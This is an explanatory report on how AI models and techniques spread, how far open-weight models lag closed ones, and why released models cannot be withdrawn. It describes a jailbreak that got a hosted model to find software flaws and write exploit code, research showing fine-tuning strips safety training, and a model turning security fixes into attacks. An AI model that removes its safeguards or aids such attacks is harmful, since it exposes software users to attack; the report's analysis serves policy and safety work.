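# How AI techniques spread, and whether their spread can be undone

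## What spreads when an AI capability spreads?

In artificial intelligence, diffusion means the spread of models, methods, data or know-how from one developer to others. It happens when a student downloads a finished model or when a rival company rebuilds a product from its published description. Governments and developers care about diffusion because it determines how many people can use a capability, for good or ill, and because parts of it seem permanent. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on how to govern openly released models, says they come with "no undo button". Some of the other things that spread are even harder to take back than models.

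### How developers make and serve a language model

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It uses a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. Each connection's strength is a number called a weight, and a large model has billions of weights. A training algorithm sets them by running examples through the network, measuring the errors and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce those errors. It repeats this an enormous number of times, and the resulting weights contain what the model has learned.

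Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage. The developer runs a huge body of text, much of it from the internet, through the network until the model has picked up grammar, facts and a fair amount of programming. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The processing power used is usually called compute.

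A freshly pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so developers fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training adjusts its weights to make answers that earn a higher reward more likely. When the reward comes from an automatic check, such as comparing an answer with the known solution to a maths problem or running tests on code, developers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This stage also includes safety training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Safety training changes the same weights as all the other training, so someone who has the weights can train the model again and undo much of the safety training.

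Some models also learn to work through a problem at length before they answer. These are called reasoning models, and the text of their intermediate work is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and stays dry until it is drowned. A system without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and gave a justification for it. A reasoning system tried a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against each line, and settled on a coffee bean. The trace records the steps as well as the answer, which makes it good material for training another model.

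When a model is ready, its developer has to decide how other people will access it. The weights of a hosted model stay on the developer's servers, and users send it text through an app or an API, the interface that lets outside programs send requests and receive answers. An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to the unrestricted release of weights, data and code. One of the middle levels lets customers fine-tune a hosted model without getting a copy of its weights.

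Whether a developer hosts a model or releases its weights determines who can intervene later. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found and banned accounts that were misusing its hosted model Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware has no account to ban. But a free download is little use to a person without the hardware to run it. *Beyond Release* (2025) similarly argues that debates about openness have focused too much on which components a developer releases and too little on access to them.

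### Five things that can spread

The weights are the most tangible of the five because they are a file. A model with 175 billion weights, the size of OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020, takes up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Whoever has the file skips the cost of training. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo estimated that saving at hundreds of millions of dollars or more, while running a large language model usually costs less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). He added that the holder needs some competence in machine learning and may need to know the model's exact architecture, which the weights do not always reveal, but he thought these "fairly small potatoes" compared with producing the weights.

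Anyone who holds a model's file can also alter the model. The NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Department of Commerce, points out that fine-tuning a model, compressing it or merging it with another takes far less skill and computing power than training a new one. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in a joint paper, described in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), that the same operations can weaken a model's built-in protections without reducing its performance on tasks. The file does not explain how the developers made the model, and most developers of open-weight models do not release their training data.

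That account is the recipe, which consists of the algorithm, the preparation of the data, the design of the rewards and the order of the stages. Anyone who can read a technical paper can learn it, but using it takes chips, data and skilled staff. For those who have these, the recipe is more useful than the weights in one respect, because it lets them build new models, such as larger ones or ones without safety training. Parts of a recipe can also spread separately. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies by the researcher Ben Cottier, describes a "diffusion cascade", in which datasets, smaller models, software tools and published details of method spread first and make it easier for others to build the large model. A developer that guards its weights closely can therefore still help others build a similar model by releasing these other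 things.

Outputs are a model's answers, along with its reasoning traces where the developer shows them. Every user has some, and a developer can collect them and train another model on them, which is called distillation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from leading ones. But fine-tuning starts from a model that somebody has already pretrained at great expense. Distillation also needs a teacher model that already has the ability, so on its own it lets a developer catch up but does not push the best models further. It works even on hosted models, whose weights nobody outside the company hosting them has seen.

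Tacit knowledge, or know-how that nobody has written down, also spreads. It includes knowing which warning signs in a training run matter and what to try when thousands of chips fall out of sync. Only people can hold it, and they pass it on mainly by working together. It lets a team get a recipe to work without using up its budget on failed attempts. Cottier estimated that a team building a model like GPT-3 needed at least two years of collective experience with language models of a billion weights or more.

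Of the five, the knowledge that a result is possible contains the least detail. Anyone can get it from the news, and although it isn't enough to build anything, it helps people decide where to put their money and effort. Cottier thought that Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power for a model like GPT-3 and mainly lacked an understanding of how useful one would be. More recently, Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* reported that in early December 2026 the US National Security Agency said discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption. According to the same article, a joint statement with other officials called the risk neither immediate nor widespread. The agency didn't specify the discoveries, but cryptographers elsewhere now have a reason to look for them.

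### The routes

Cottier's study names four routes by which one developer comes to have what another had first, including open publication, replication and incremental research. Open publication is the simplest, in which the original developer makes its work public or lets someone else do so. Replication means rebuilding a known model or result from its description, without the original weights. For his case studies, Cottier used a strict definition, in which the new model starts from random weights, has an identical architecture and scores within 2% of the original on the same tests. Few projects aim to match the original so closely. More often a team does incremental research, making a fairly small change to an existing method and ending up with something as good or better.

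Multiple discovery, in which two groups reach the same idea independently, is unusual on this list because nothing has to pass between the groups. It matters for judging secrecy because, if a second group was about to find a method anyway, the developer that kept it secret gained only the time until that group found it.

Distillation is a fifth route, and it works through ordinary requests to a hosted model. Leaks and theft are a sixth. Cottier set them aside in 2022 because they did not seem to have played a part so far, although the introduction to *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* names both as ways for AI to spread. Since then, a Meta language model has leaked online, according to March 2023 press coverage cited by the NTIA. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that no confirmed, publicly documented case of stolen weights was known as of December 2025.

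That record is weak evidence of how hard a theft would be. The Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below the third of five security levels devised by the research organisation RAND. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah. Gupta writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* that protection at that level may deter criminals but not a capable state, and that a thief could get in over the network or through physical access. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official quoted in the article, said that better protection would mean cutting systems off from outside networks and limiting what employees can access. Such measures could also slow the companies' research.

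The last route is the job market. An engineer who moves to a competitor can leave every file behind and still bring years of experience, including knowing what did not work. A contract can forbid copying documents but can hardly stop the engineer from using their judgement.

Each route carries a different load, and a developer who closes one may leave the others open:

| Event | Weights | Recipe | Outputs | Unwritten know-how | Knowledge that it is possible |
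|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer only announces a result | no | no | no | no | yes |
| It offers a hosted model | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| It publishes a detailed paper but no model | no | mostly | a few samples | little | yes |
| It publishes the weights but no paper | yes | no | as many as anyone cares to generate | no | yes |
| An engineer joins a rival | no | in part | no | yes | yes |

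The last column has a "yes" in every row.

### Three tests of irreversibility

Writers on AI policy often call the release of weights irreversible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that a model's risks spread "internationally and irreversibly" once its weights are released. The word usually means that nobody can collect the copies, which is only one of three distinct difficulties.

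- **Removal:** can anyone remove every copy?
- **Loss:** can people lose the ability to make the thing again?
- **Blocking:** if neither happens, can someone still prevent its use by other means?

A step is fully irreversible when all three answers are no. Removing copies does little to reverse the step if the people who gave them up can build new ones, and neither does losing the ability to build them while one working copy survives.

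Suppose a company puts a model file on a public website. After people have downloaded it a thousand times, the company changes its mind and deletes the file.

Attempts to withdraw a released model fail almost at once, because the company can delete only its own upload. If it asked a thousand downloaders to delete their copies and 99% complied, ten copies would remain, and anyone who had one could make the model public again. Hosting platforms can help by taking down the copies they find. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a significant barrier to casual users, though not to determined ones. Some releases never depended on a hosting platform. According to the NTIA, the French company Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7b through BitTorrent, a system in which users pass files directly to one another and no single party has control. The company also can't fix the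 copies other people have. It can offer a corrected version, but nobody has to install it.

If every copy of the model vanished overnight, the company could train it again, because it would still have its recipe, data and staff. Most of the downloaders could not, because the file doesn't include the recipe, and even with the recipe, training a leading model would cost them hundreds of millions of dollars. If the company had also published the recipe, any well-funded laboratory could start over. Some downloaders may also have used the model's answers to train their own models, which would be unaffected by the loss of the original.

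Whether anyone can block a use depends on the model's size and on what people want from it. Large or heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, as the NTIA observes, so people can send takedown requests to the operators. A small model running on a laptop has no such operator. Suppliers of physical materials can also block some uses. For example, someone who designs a pathogen with a model's help may still need to buy synthetic DNA, and suppliers can screen their orders. Screening stops that one use without affecting others, and it works only for dangers that somebody has foreseen.

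If the company had hosted the model instead, it could have switched off its servers, and a thousand customers would have lost access the same afternoon. They would still have any answers they had saved. The company's engineers would still know how to build the model, and competitors would know that someone had built it.

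## How soon do others match a new AI capability?

Measured times to match a new AI capability range from about three months to almost two years. The range reflects both real differences in speed and differences in what researchers count as a match. GPT-2 and GPT-3, the two best-known early cases, show how much the time depends on who is trying to catch up and how much they can spend.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

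In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that had 1.5 billion weights and could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. The company published a paper but released only a much smaller version of the model, because it worried that people would use the full one to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam. Over the following months it released successively larger versions, which gave it time to see how people used each one.

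In August 2019, six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2 and before the last stage of its release, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own full-size version. They had no previous experience with language models. They adapted code that another research group had released, and because OpenAI had not released its training data, they collected web pages in the way OpenAI's paper described. They estimated the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI reported that same month that it had spoken with several groups that had already replicated GPT-2.

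OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019 and wrote that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Other groups had released larger models in the meantime, but OpenAI kept to its schedule because it wanted to give future developers a complete example of a staged release.

GPT-3 followed in May 2020 with more than a hundred times as many weights as GPT-2, and students could no longer afford to match it. Cottier studied nine language models from this period for Rethink Priorities and classed seven of them, including GPT-3, as GPT-3-like. To qualify, a model had to predict text, use all its weights for every prediction and have taken at least 10²³ operations to train. For each of the nine, he estimated the date, computing power, cost, team size and how the model compared with GPT-3.

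Seven months after GPT-3, DeepMind had a better model, Gopher. It took 23 months for outsiders to be able to download a model as good as GPT-3. That model was OPT-175B, which Meta AI Research built as a deliberate copy of GPT-3 and shared with researchers who applied. Cottier knew of only one other explicit attempt to copy GPT-3, by the independent research collective EleutherAI, and it had not succeeded.

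Outsiders could not see the seven-month gap at the time. DeepMind finished Gopher in December 2020 but, by Cottier's estimate, held back the paper for about nine months after it could have been ready. Anyone who measured the gap between public announcements would have thought DeepMind was much further behind than it was.

Meta's copy cost far less than the original, partly because chips had improved:

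| | GPT-3 (May 2020) | OPT-175B (May 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost of the final training run | $12 million (5–33 million) | $1.7 million (1.5–2.3 million) |
| All computing, including experiments and failed attempts | $49 million (15–130 million) | $6 million (4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The figures are Cottier's estimates, and he was 90% confident that the true costs lay within the bracketed ranges. For both models, the final run made up less than a third of the computing cost, so a headline "cost of training" that counts only that run leaves out most of what a newcomer would have to pay.

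Computing power was the main obstacle for those who tried to replicate GPT-3, followed by skilled staff. Data mattered much less. Cottier estimated that in an average project, computing cost about 16 times as much as salaries and about 31 times as much as collecting the raw text. A larger computing budget could partly make up for less skill. With around $2 million for computing, only the top three to seven laboratories had the people and hardware to replicate GPT-3. With $10 million, a team could make more mistakes, and about four people with at least two years of joint experience would have been enough. He was 85% confident that in the first two years every publicly known GPT-3-like model came from an AI company with more than $10 million, working alone or with a university or state body.

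### The lag of open-weight models today

Since then, researchers have mostly tracked the open-weight lag, the time between a capability first appearing in any model and first appearing in an open-weight one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI progress, measures this lag with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a single score. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged three months since January 2023, or about 7 points on the index. For January to May 2026, it found a lag of four months, or 8 points, which is similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

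Epoch AI calculates the average lag by measuring the lag on each day of the period. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model released so far and finds the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date. It grows by one day each day that no better open-weight model is released, and it shrinks when a new open-weight model catches up with a more recent leader.

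Epoch AI uses "significantly" in a statistical sense. A model's score is uncertain because it depends on which test results go into it, so Epoch recalculates all the scores many times from random redraws of those results. It counts the open-weight model as having caught up if that model scores higher than an earlier leader in at least 5% of the redraws. This rule is generous to open-weight models. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's main score to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

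Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026, shows the difference. It scored 151.6 in Epoch AI's data, above the 150.0 that GPT-5 scored in August 2025 but below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored on 18 November 2025. By those scores alone, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind when it came out. But its uncertainty range overlaps heavily with Gemini 3 Pro's, so under the generous rule the two may count as level.

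The lag on a single benchmark can differ greatly from the average over many. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that on the benchmark WeirdML, Meta's Llama-3-405B matched GPT-4 more than a year later, while DeepSeek-R1, which came four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, did not fully match it. Epoch found an average lag of three months over a period that includes both cases.

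The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI ran both kinds of model on its own tests, looked for the closed model that performed about as well as each open-weight one, and counted the months between their releases.

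The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws and breaking encryption, ranging from beginner to expert level. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February at every level of difficulty.

The higher figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. In one, a model has to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. AISI trusts this comparison less because it rests on fewer tests, and a model that stalls may lack either the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. The simulated networks also have no defenders. AISI did not tune its setup to get the most out of the open-weight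 models, so their real lag may be slightly shorter.

Most later estimates of the lag are longer than Epoch's four months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, gives a lag of about seven months, as of September 2026, for reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture assembly. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a version of the index built for hacking skills. It found that GLM-5.3, by then the top open-weight model on that version, matched the scores the closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The newest estimates, from 3 December 2026, are in Raschka's (2026) *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, which counted 93 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo.

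These figures can't be combined into a clear trend because they use different tests and different rules for what counts as a match. On hacking, AISI's range narrowed between 2025 and July 2026, and Barry's October figure is at the top of the newer range. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the lag could grow to nine months as Chinese developers lose access to rented chips and American companies make distillation harder. Nobody has yet measured a lag that long for the newest models.

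### What a lag in months leaves out

Two models can score about the same on one test and far apart on another that looks similar, so a single test may not show how far one lags behind the other. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it published results from its own testing. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* compares them with the results of closed models. On CyberGym, where a model has to find known security flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. In a third test, with a six-hour limit, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-development tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247.

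Government testers found a similar pattern in other models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. CAISI and AISI later jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but could not complete the hardest stages of an attack, and it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

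A lag calculated from public benchmarks may also be too short. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, whose questions outsiders can't see, and considers it plausible that open-weight developers work harder at raising their scores on public ones. Practical usefulness can trail test scores as well. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that no one used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that customers pay Anthropic for. "No one" is probably an exaggeration, but a model can score well on a reasoning test without being able to do a programmer's job.

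The lag also measures only how long ago closed models reached the level that open-weight models have now, not how long open-weight models will need to match today's best. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June 2026, using the Intelligence Index, a combined score published by Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2 scored 51, a level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60. Tom's Hardware reports that by late 2026 the leading closed model scored 65 on a revised version of the index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. A lag of around three months can therefore coexist with a large gap in ability.

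When a closed model makes a sudden jump, its capability lead over open-weight models grows at once, but the lag in time grows only day by day. This limits what defenders can learn from AISI's July estimate. In April 2026, the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had seen since it began testing. The open-weight models in the July comparison had caught up with closed models from before those advances, and AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether later open-weight models will match the advances.

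The date a capability first appears is also uncertain. Epoch AI can only score models with enough public results, and leading companies sometimes keep their most capable models private, which makes the measured lag too short. DeepMind's delay in disclosing Gopher made the lag look too long, because DeepMind was the follower. Open-weight developers also sometimes restrict access at first. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Z.ai was giving only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3. By October, Epoch was ranking it among open-weight models.

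Matching a model's score is also different from replicating the model. Gokaslan and Cohen replicated GPT-2 by following OpenAI's description, which showed that the description was good enough to work from. DeepMind overtook GPT-3 with its own model, which showed only that DeepMind could reach that level. Models can get similar scores after very different training. In Epoch AI's data, the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2 scores within one point of xAI's closed model Grok 4, although Epoch estimates that Grok 4 took more than a hundred times as much computing power to train. Epoch labels the Grok 4 figure speculative, but the two projects would still be very different even if the estimate were far off. A matching score may be enough for someone who wants to use the capability, but testing whether a published recipe works requires a replication.

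The lag measures only how long the first follower took, so it can be short even if everyone else is years behind. DeepMind took seven months to match GPT-3, but in November 2022, two and a half years after the GPT-3 paper, Cottier was 90% confident that the public still could not freely download any clearly better model. Once someone releases a model's weights, the number of users can grow much faster than the number of builders. Cottier estimated that hundreds to thousands of people had the skills and money to run a GPT-3-like model themselves in 2022. Running one such model, BLOOM, for a day cost about $240 in computing and produced about 150 million words, which would have cost about $4,000 through OpenAI's API.

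Later open-weight models have also been cheap to run. AISI put the price of one long simulated attack at about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far. Hardware has become less of a barrier too. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the best models.

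For some uses, a model that trails the leading ones is good enough. Software developers often publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users, and in the meantime an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The model was six to seven months behind the leading models at the time, by Epoch's measure.

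## Can a released model be withdrawn?

Between 2019 and 2025, developers tried to withdraw at least five well-known AI models or apps after outsiders had obtained copies, but copies of all five still existed afterward. Withdrawing a hosted model is much easier.

### Five attempts

Microsoft made the fastest attempt to withdraw a model. On 15 April 2024, a team at Microsoft Research Asia released WizardLM-2, a family of three language models. Within hours, Microsoft deleted it from GitHub and Hugging Face, the main websites for sharing code and models. The team apologised for having "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, according to Android Authority. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024) reports that company policy requires a Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication.

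404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people downloaded the model in the few hours before Microsoft withdrew it, then uploaded it again to the same two websites. OctoAI, a company that ran open-weight models for customers, had already put the largest version on its service. It kept the model online after the withdrawal and ran its own toxicity test.

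The makers of DeepNude, an app that turned photos of clothed women into fake nudes, withdrew it four days after its release, once an article on the news site Motherboard had drawn attention to it. They had released it for Windows and Linux on 23 June 2019, according to Mic's *An app that makes deepfake nudes was shut down by its creator*, and charged $50 to remove a large watermark from the results. "The probability that people will misuse it is too high," they wrote, as quoted in the BBC's *App that can remove women's clothes from images shut down*.

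By then the code had spread across the internet, as Poynter (2019) reported, and GitHub announced that it would remove the versions on its platform. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns against image-based abuse, said it wished there were a way to disable every copy, according to AFP (2019). The makers could not do this because the app ran on users' own computers.

In 2025 Microsoft withdrew another model, this time because people were misusing it. On 25 August it released VibeVoice-TTS, which turns a script into up to 90 minutes of speech with as many as four voices. Microsoft deleted the larger version of the model and all the code on 4 September, according to the notes in PyPI's *VibeVoice* (2025), a backup that a user posted to the public library of Python software. Microsoft reopened the code page a day later, without the code, and said it would stay that way until the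 company was confident that "out-of-scope use is no longer possible". Keeping the page empty could not prevent such use, because the backup already contained the code from about two days before the deletion.

The official page for Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) now says only that the company removed the code after discovering uses inconsistent with its intent. The page still links to the weights of the smaller version. A copy of the larger version, which has about 7 billion weights, was still on Hugging Face in August 2026.

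On 24 February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA only to researchers who applied and accepted a noncommercial licence. A week later someone posted a BitTorrent link to the whole package on the forum 4chan, as *Runaway LLaMA* recounts. The largest of the four versions had 65 billion weights, and LLaMA beat GPT-3 on all 20 tasks on which the two were compared. Meta did not deny the leak when Vice asked about it for *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, and it began sending takedown requests.

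In one of these requests, Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email*, dated 20 March 2023, an agent for the company asked GitHub to remove a page called llama-dl, which offered a script for downloading the weights. GitHub disabled the page and other users' copies of it, 403 pages in all. The user who had posted the script then filed a counter-notice, arguing that copyright did not protect it. GitHub restores disputed material after 10 to 14 days unless the owner sues, according to its *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*. It restored the script, and Plagiarism Today's *3 Count* found no sign that Meta had taken further legal action. Meanwhile, anyone with the BitTorrent link could still get the weights.

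The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 had been public for nearly two years when the company Runway removed it from Hugging Face in August 2024. Its training data came from LAION-5B, a collection of links to images on the web, in which researchers had found child sexual abuse material. LAION, the organisation behind the collection, published a cleaned-up version that same month, which helps with future models but doesn't change existing ones. David Thiel, the Stanford researcher who had investigated the collection, said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Runway described its removal as a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained, so it may not have been trying to stop people from using them.

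Other users soon re-uploaded the model. Comfy-Org, which develops software for running image models, keeps an archive copy, *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, and describes it as hash-identical to Runway's file. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical.

### Why copies persist

Someone who wants to remove a model has to find every mirror, which is a copy on another page or site. BitTorrent makes this harder because it splits a file into pieces, and each person who downloads a piece can pass it on to others. Deleting the page with the link does not stop people already sharing the file, and a newcomer can get a complete copy as long as the people online have all the pieces between them.

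Many copies differ from the original. Fine-tuning the whole model produces a new file that is about as large as the original and works without it. Converting a model for other hardware also produces a new file. In June 2026, for example, a developer published *VibeVoice CoreAI* on Hugging Face, a version of the deleted 7-billion-weight model that stores the weights at lower precision and runs on Apple computers. A platform that searched for the original file's hash would miss this version, because any change to a file changes its hash.

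Another kind of derivative contains only the changes. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, produces this kind by leaving the original weights alone and training a small add-on. Suppose the weights in one layer of a model form a table *W* of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA adds the product of two smaller tables, *B* with 4,096 rows and 8 columns and *A* with 8 rows and 4,096 columns, so the layer uses *W* + *BA*. The add-on stores only *B* and *A*, which together have 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many as *W*.

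A LoRA add-on is easy to make and share. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), a study of image models on the model-sharing sites Hugging Face and Civitai, suggests that most deepfake models are LoRA add-ons. An add-on does nothing without the original model, so removing every copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 would disable all the add-ons built for it. But this dependence also makes removal harder, because everyone who uses an add-on has a reason to keep the original.

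A licence is little help against someone whose name the developer doesn't know. Meta's licence for Llama 3, a later model, requires anyone whose licence Meta terminates to delete the weights and everything derived from them, according to the legal analysis site ConductAtlas. Meta could enforce this against a company with a known address, but it would have to identify an anonymous 4chan user first, and even then it would struggle to confirm that the user had deleted every copy. Stability AI released the first version of Stable Diffusion with a licence and a user agreement, but *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) argues that such terms are effectively unenforceable for an open-weight model.

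The licence can also protect people who keep copies. Microsoft had released VibeVoice under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, alter and redistribute the material. According to the description of *vibevoice-models*, a mirror on Hugging Face, this licence still applies to the weights Microsoft removed. If so, hosting them is not in itself infringement.

### Switching off a hosted model

Anthropic released two versions of the same hosted model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Three days later, Anthropic received a US export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from accessing either version. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both versions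 for everyone.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit the flaw.

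The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Fortune (2026) reported that the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had confirmed the decision.

The suspension stopped all use of the model at once, including use through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It also gave Anthropic time to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also interrupts harmless programming work more often. Every user who came back got the new safeguard. Anthropic also required customers' data from Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days, so it could look for misuse in the three days before the suspension.

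Suspending Fable 5 could not erase the answers users had already saved or the Amazon researchers' knowledge of their technique. People could also still get the same abilities from other models. When Anthropic tested less capable models, several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and all of them could write the same demonstration. These were Anthropic's own tests, and it had an interest in showing that the jailbreak was minor. If the results are right, the suspension did little to stop anyone from finding those particular flaws.

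The suspension did block use, though. Anthropic could even have met the test of removal by permanently deleting the weights, if nobody had stolen a copy, but it could then have trained the model again.

### What a partial withdrawal achieves

Delisting an open-weight model makes it harder to find, but sometimes delays people by only a few minutes. In *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user who wanted to train Stable Diffusion 1.5 further could not open Runway's page and asked for access. Another user replied with a link to a page with the same content. In May 2025, nine months after Runway removed the model, *Deepfakes on Demand* put its downloads at more than 3 million a month. Delisting may still deter casual users, but it doesn't remove other copies or stop people from using them.

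Aging may reduce a model's use more than delisting does. Hugging Face's *SD v1.5*, the main replacement page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, showed 3.77 million downloads in April 2025 and 2.36 million in November. Over the same period, downloads of a companion model for filling in parts of an image fell from 3.31 million to 476,000. These are only two snapshots, and downloads don't measure the number of users, because automated systems can fetch the same file repeatedly. But a decline makes sense, since newer image generators are much better.

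In principle, an unpopular model could disappear once its last owner deletes it, but nobody could confirm this, and by then better models would probably do the same things. The people a developer most wants to stop may be the last to stop using the model. According to ABC News, Stanford researchers had identified a lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion as the most popular model for generating explicit imagery, and users who value the weak filtering have less reason to switch to a newer model with stronger filtering.

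Hosting platforms can also refuse to host derivatives of a released model. In 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai banned models that imitate real people. Users had used many of these models to make pornography without the subjects' consent. By July, users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Hugging Face's rules prohibit nonconsensual sexual content, but *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) points out that enforcing them depends on users' reports and on moderation at a very large scale.

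Moderators don't always apply the rules evenly, either. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that Hugging Face had taken down models that made the Chinese president sing while leaving up equivalent ones of Joe Biden.

Better coordination between platforms would make banned models harder to find, but it would not pass the blocking test. Someone who had saved one of the Civitai models and a copy of Stable Diffusion before the ban could keep making images without visiting either site.

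## Can safety training survive the release of a model's weights?

Nobody can recall every copy of a released model, but the copies would be less dangerous if they kept refusing harmful requests. Published research has found, however, that someone with the weights can cheaply remove most of a model's refusals with little loss of ability.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences built in. It scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how fully and convincingly they complied. Because tampering can also wreck a model, a result counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning. Without that limit, one model became very compliant while its accuracy on the general test fell from 59% to 18%. Within the limit, every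 model scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of tampering.

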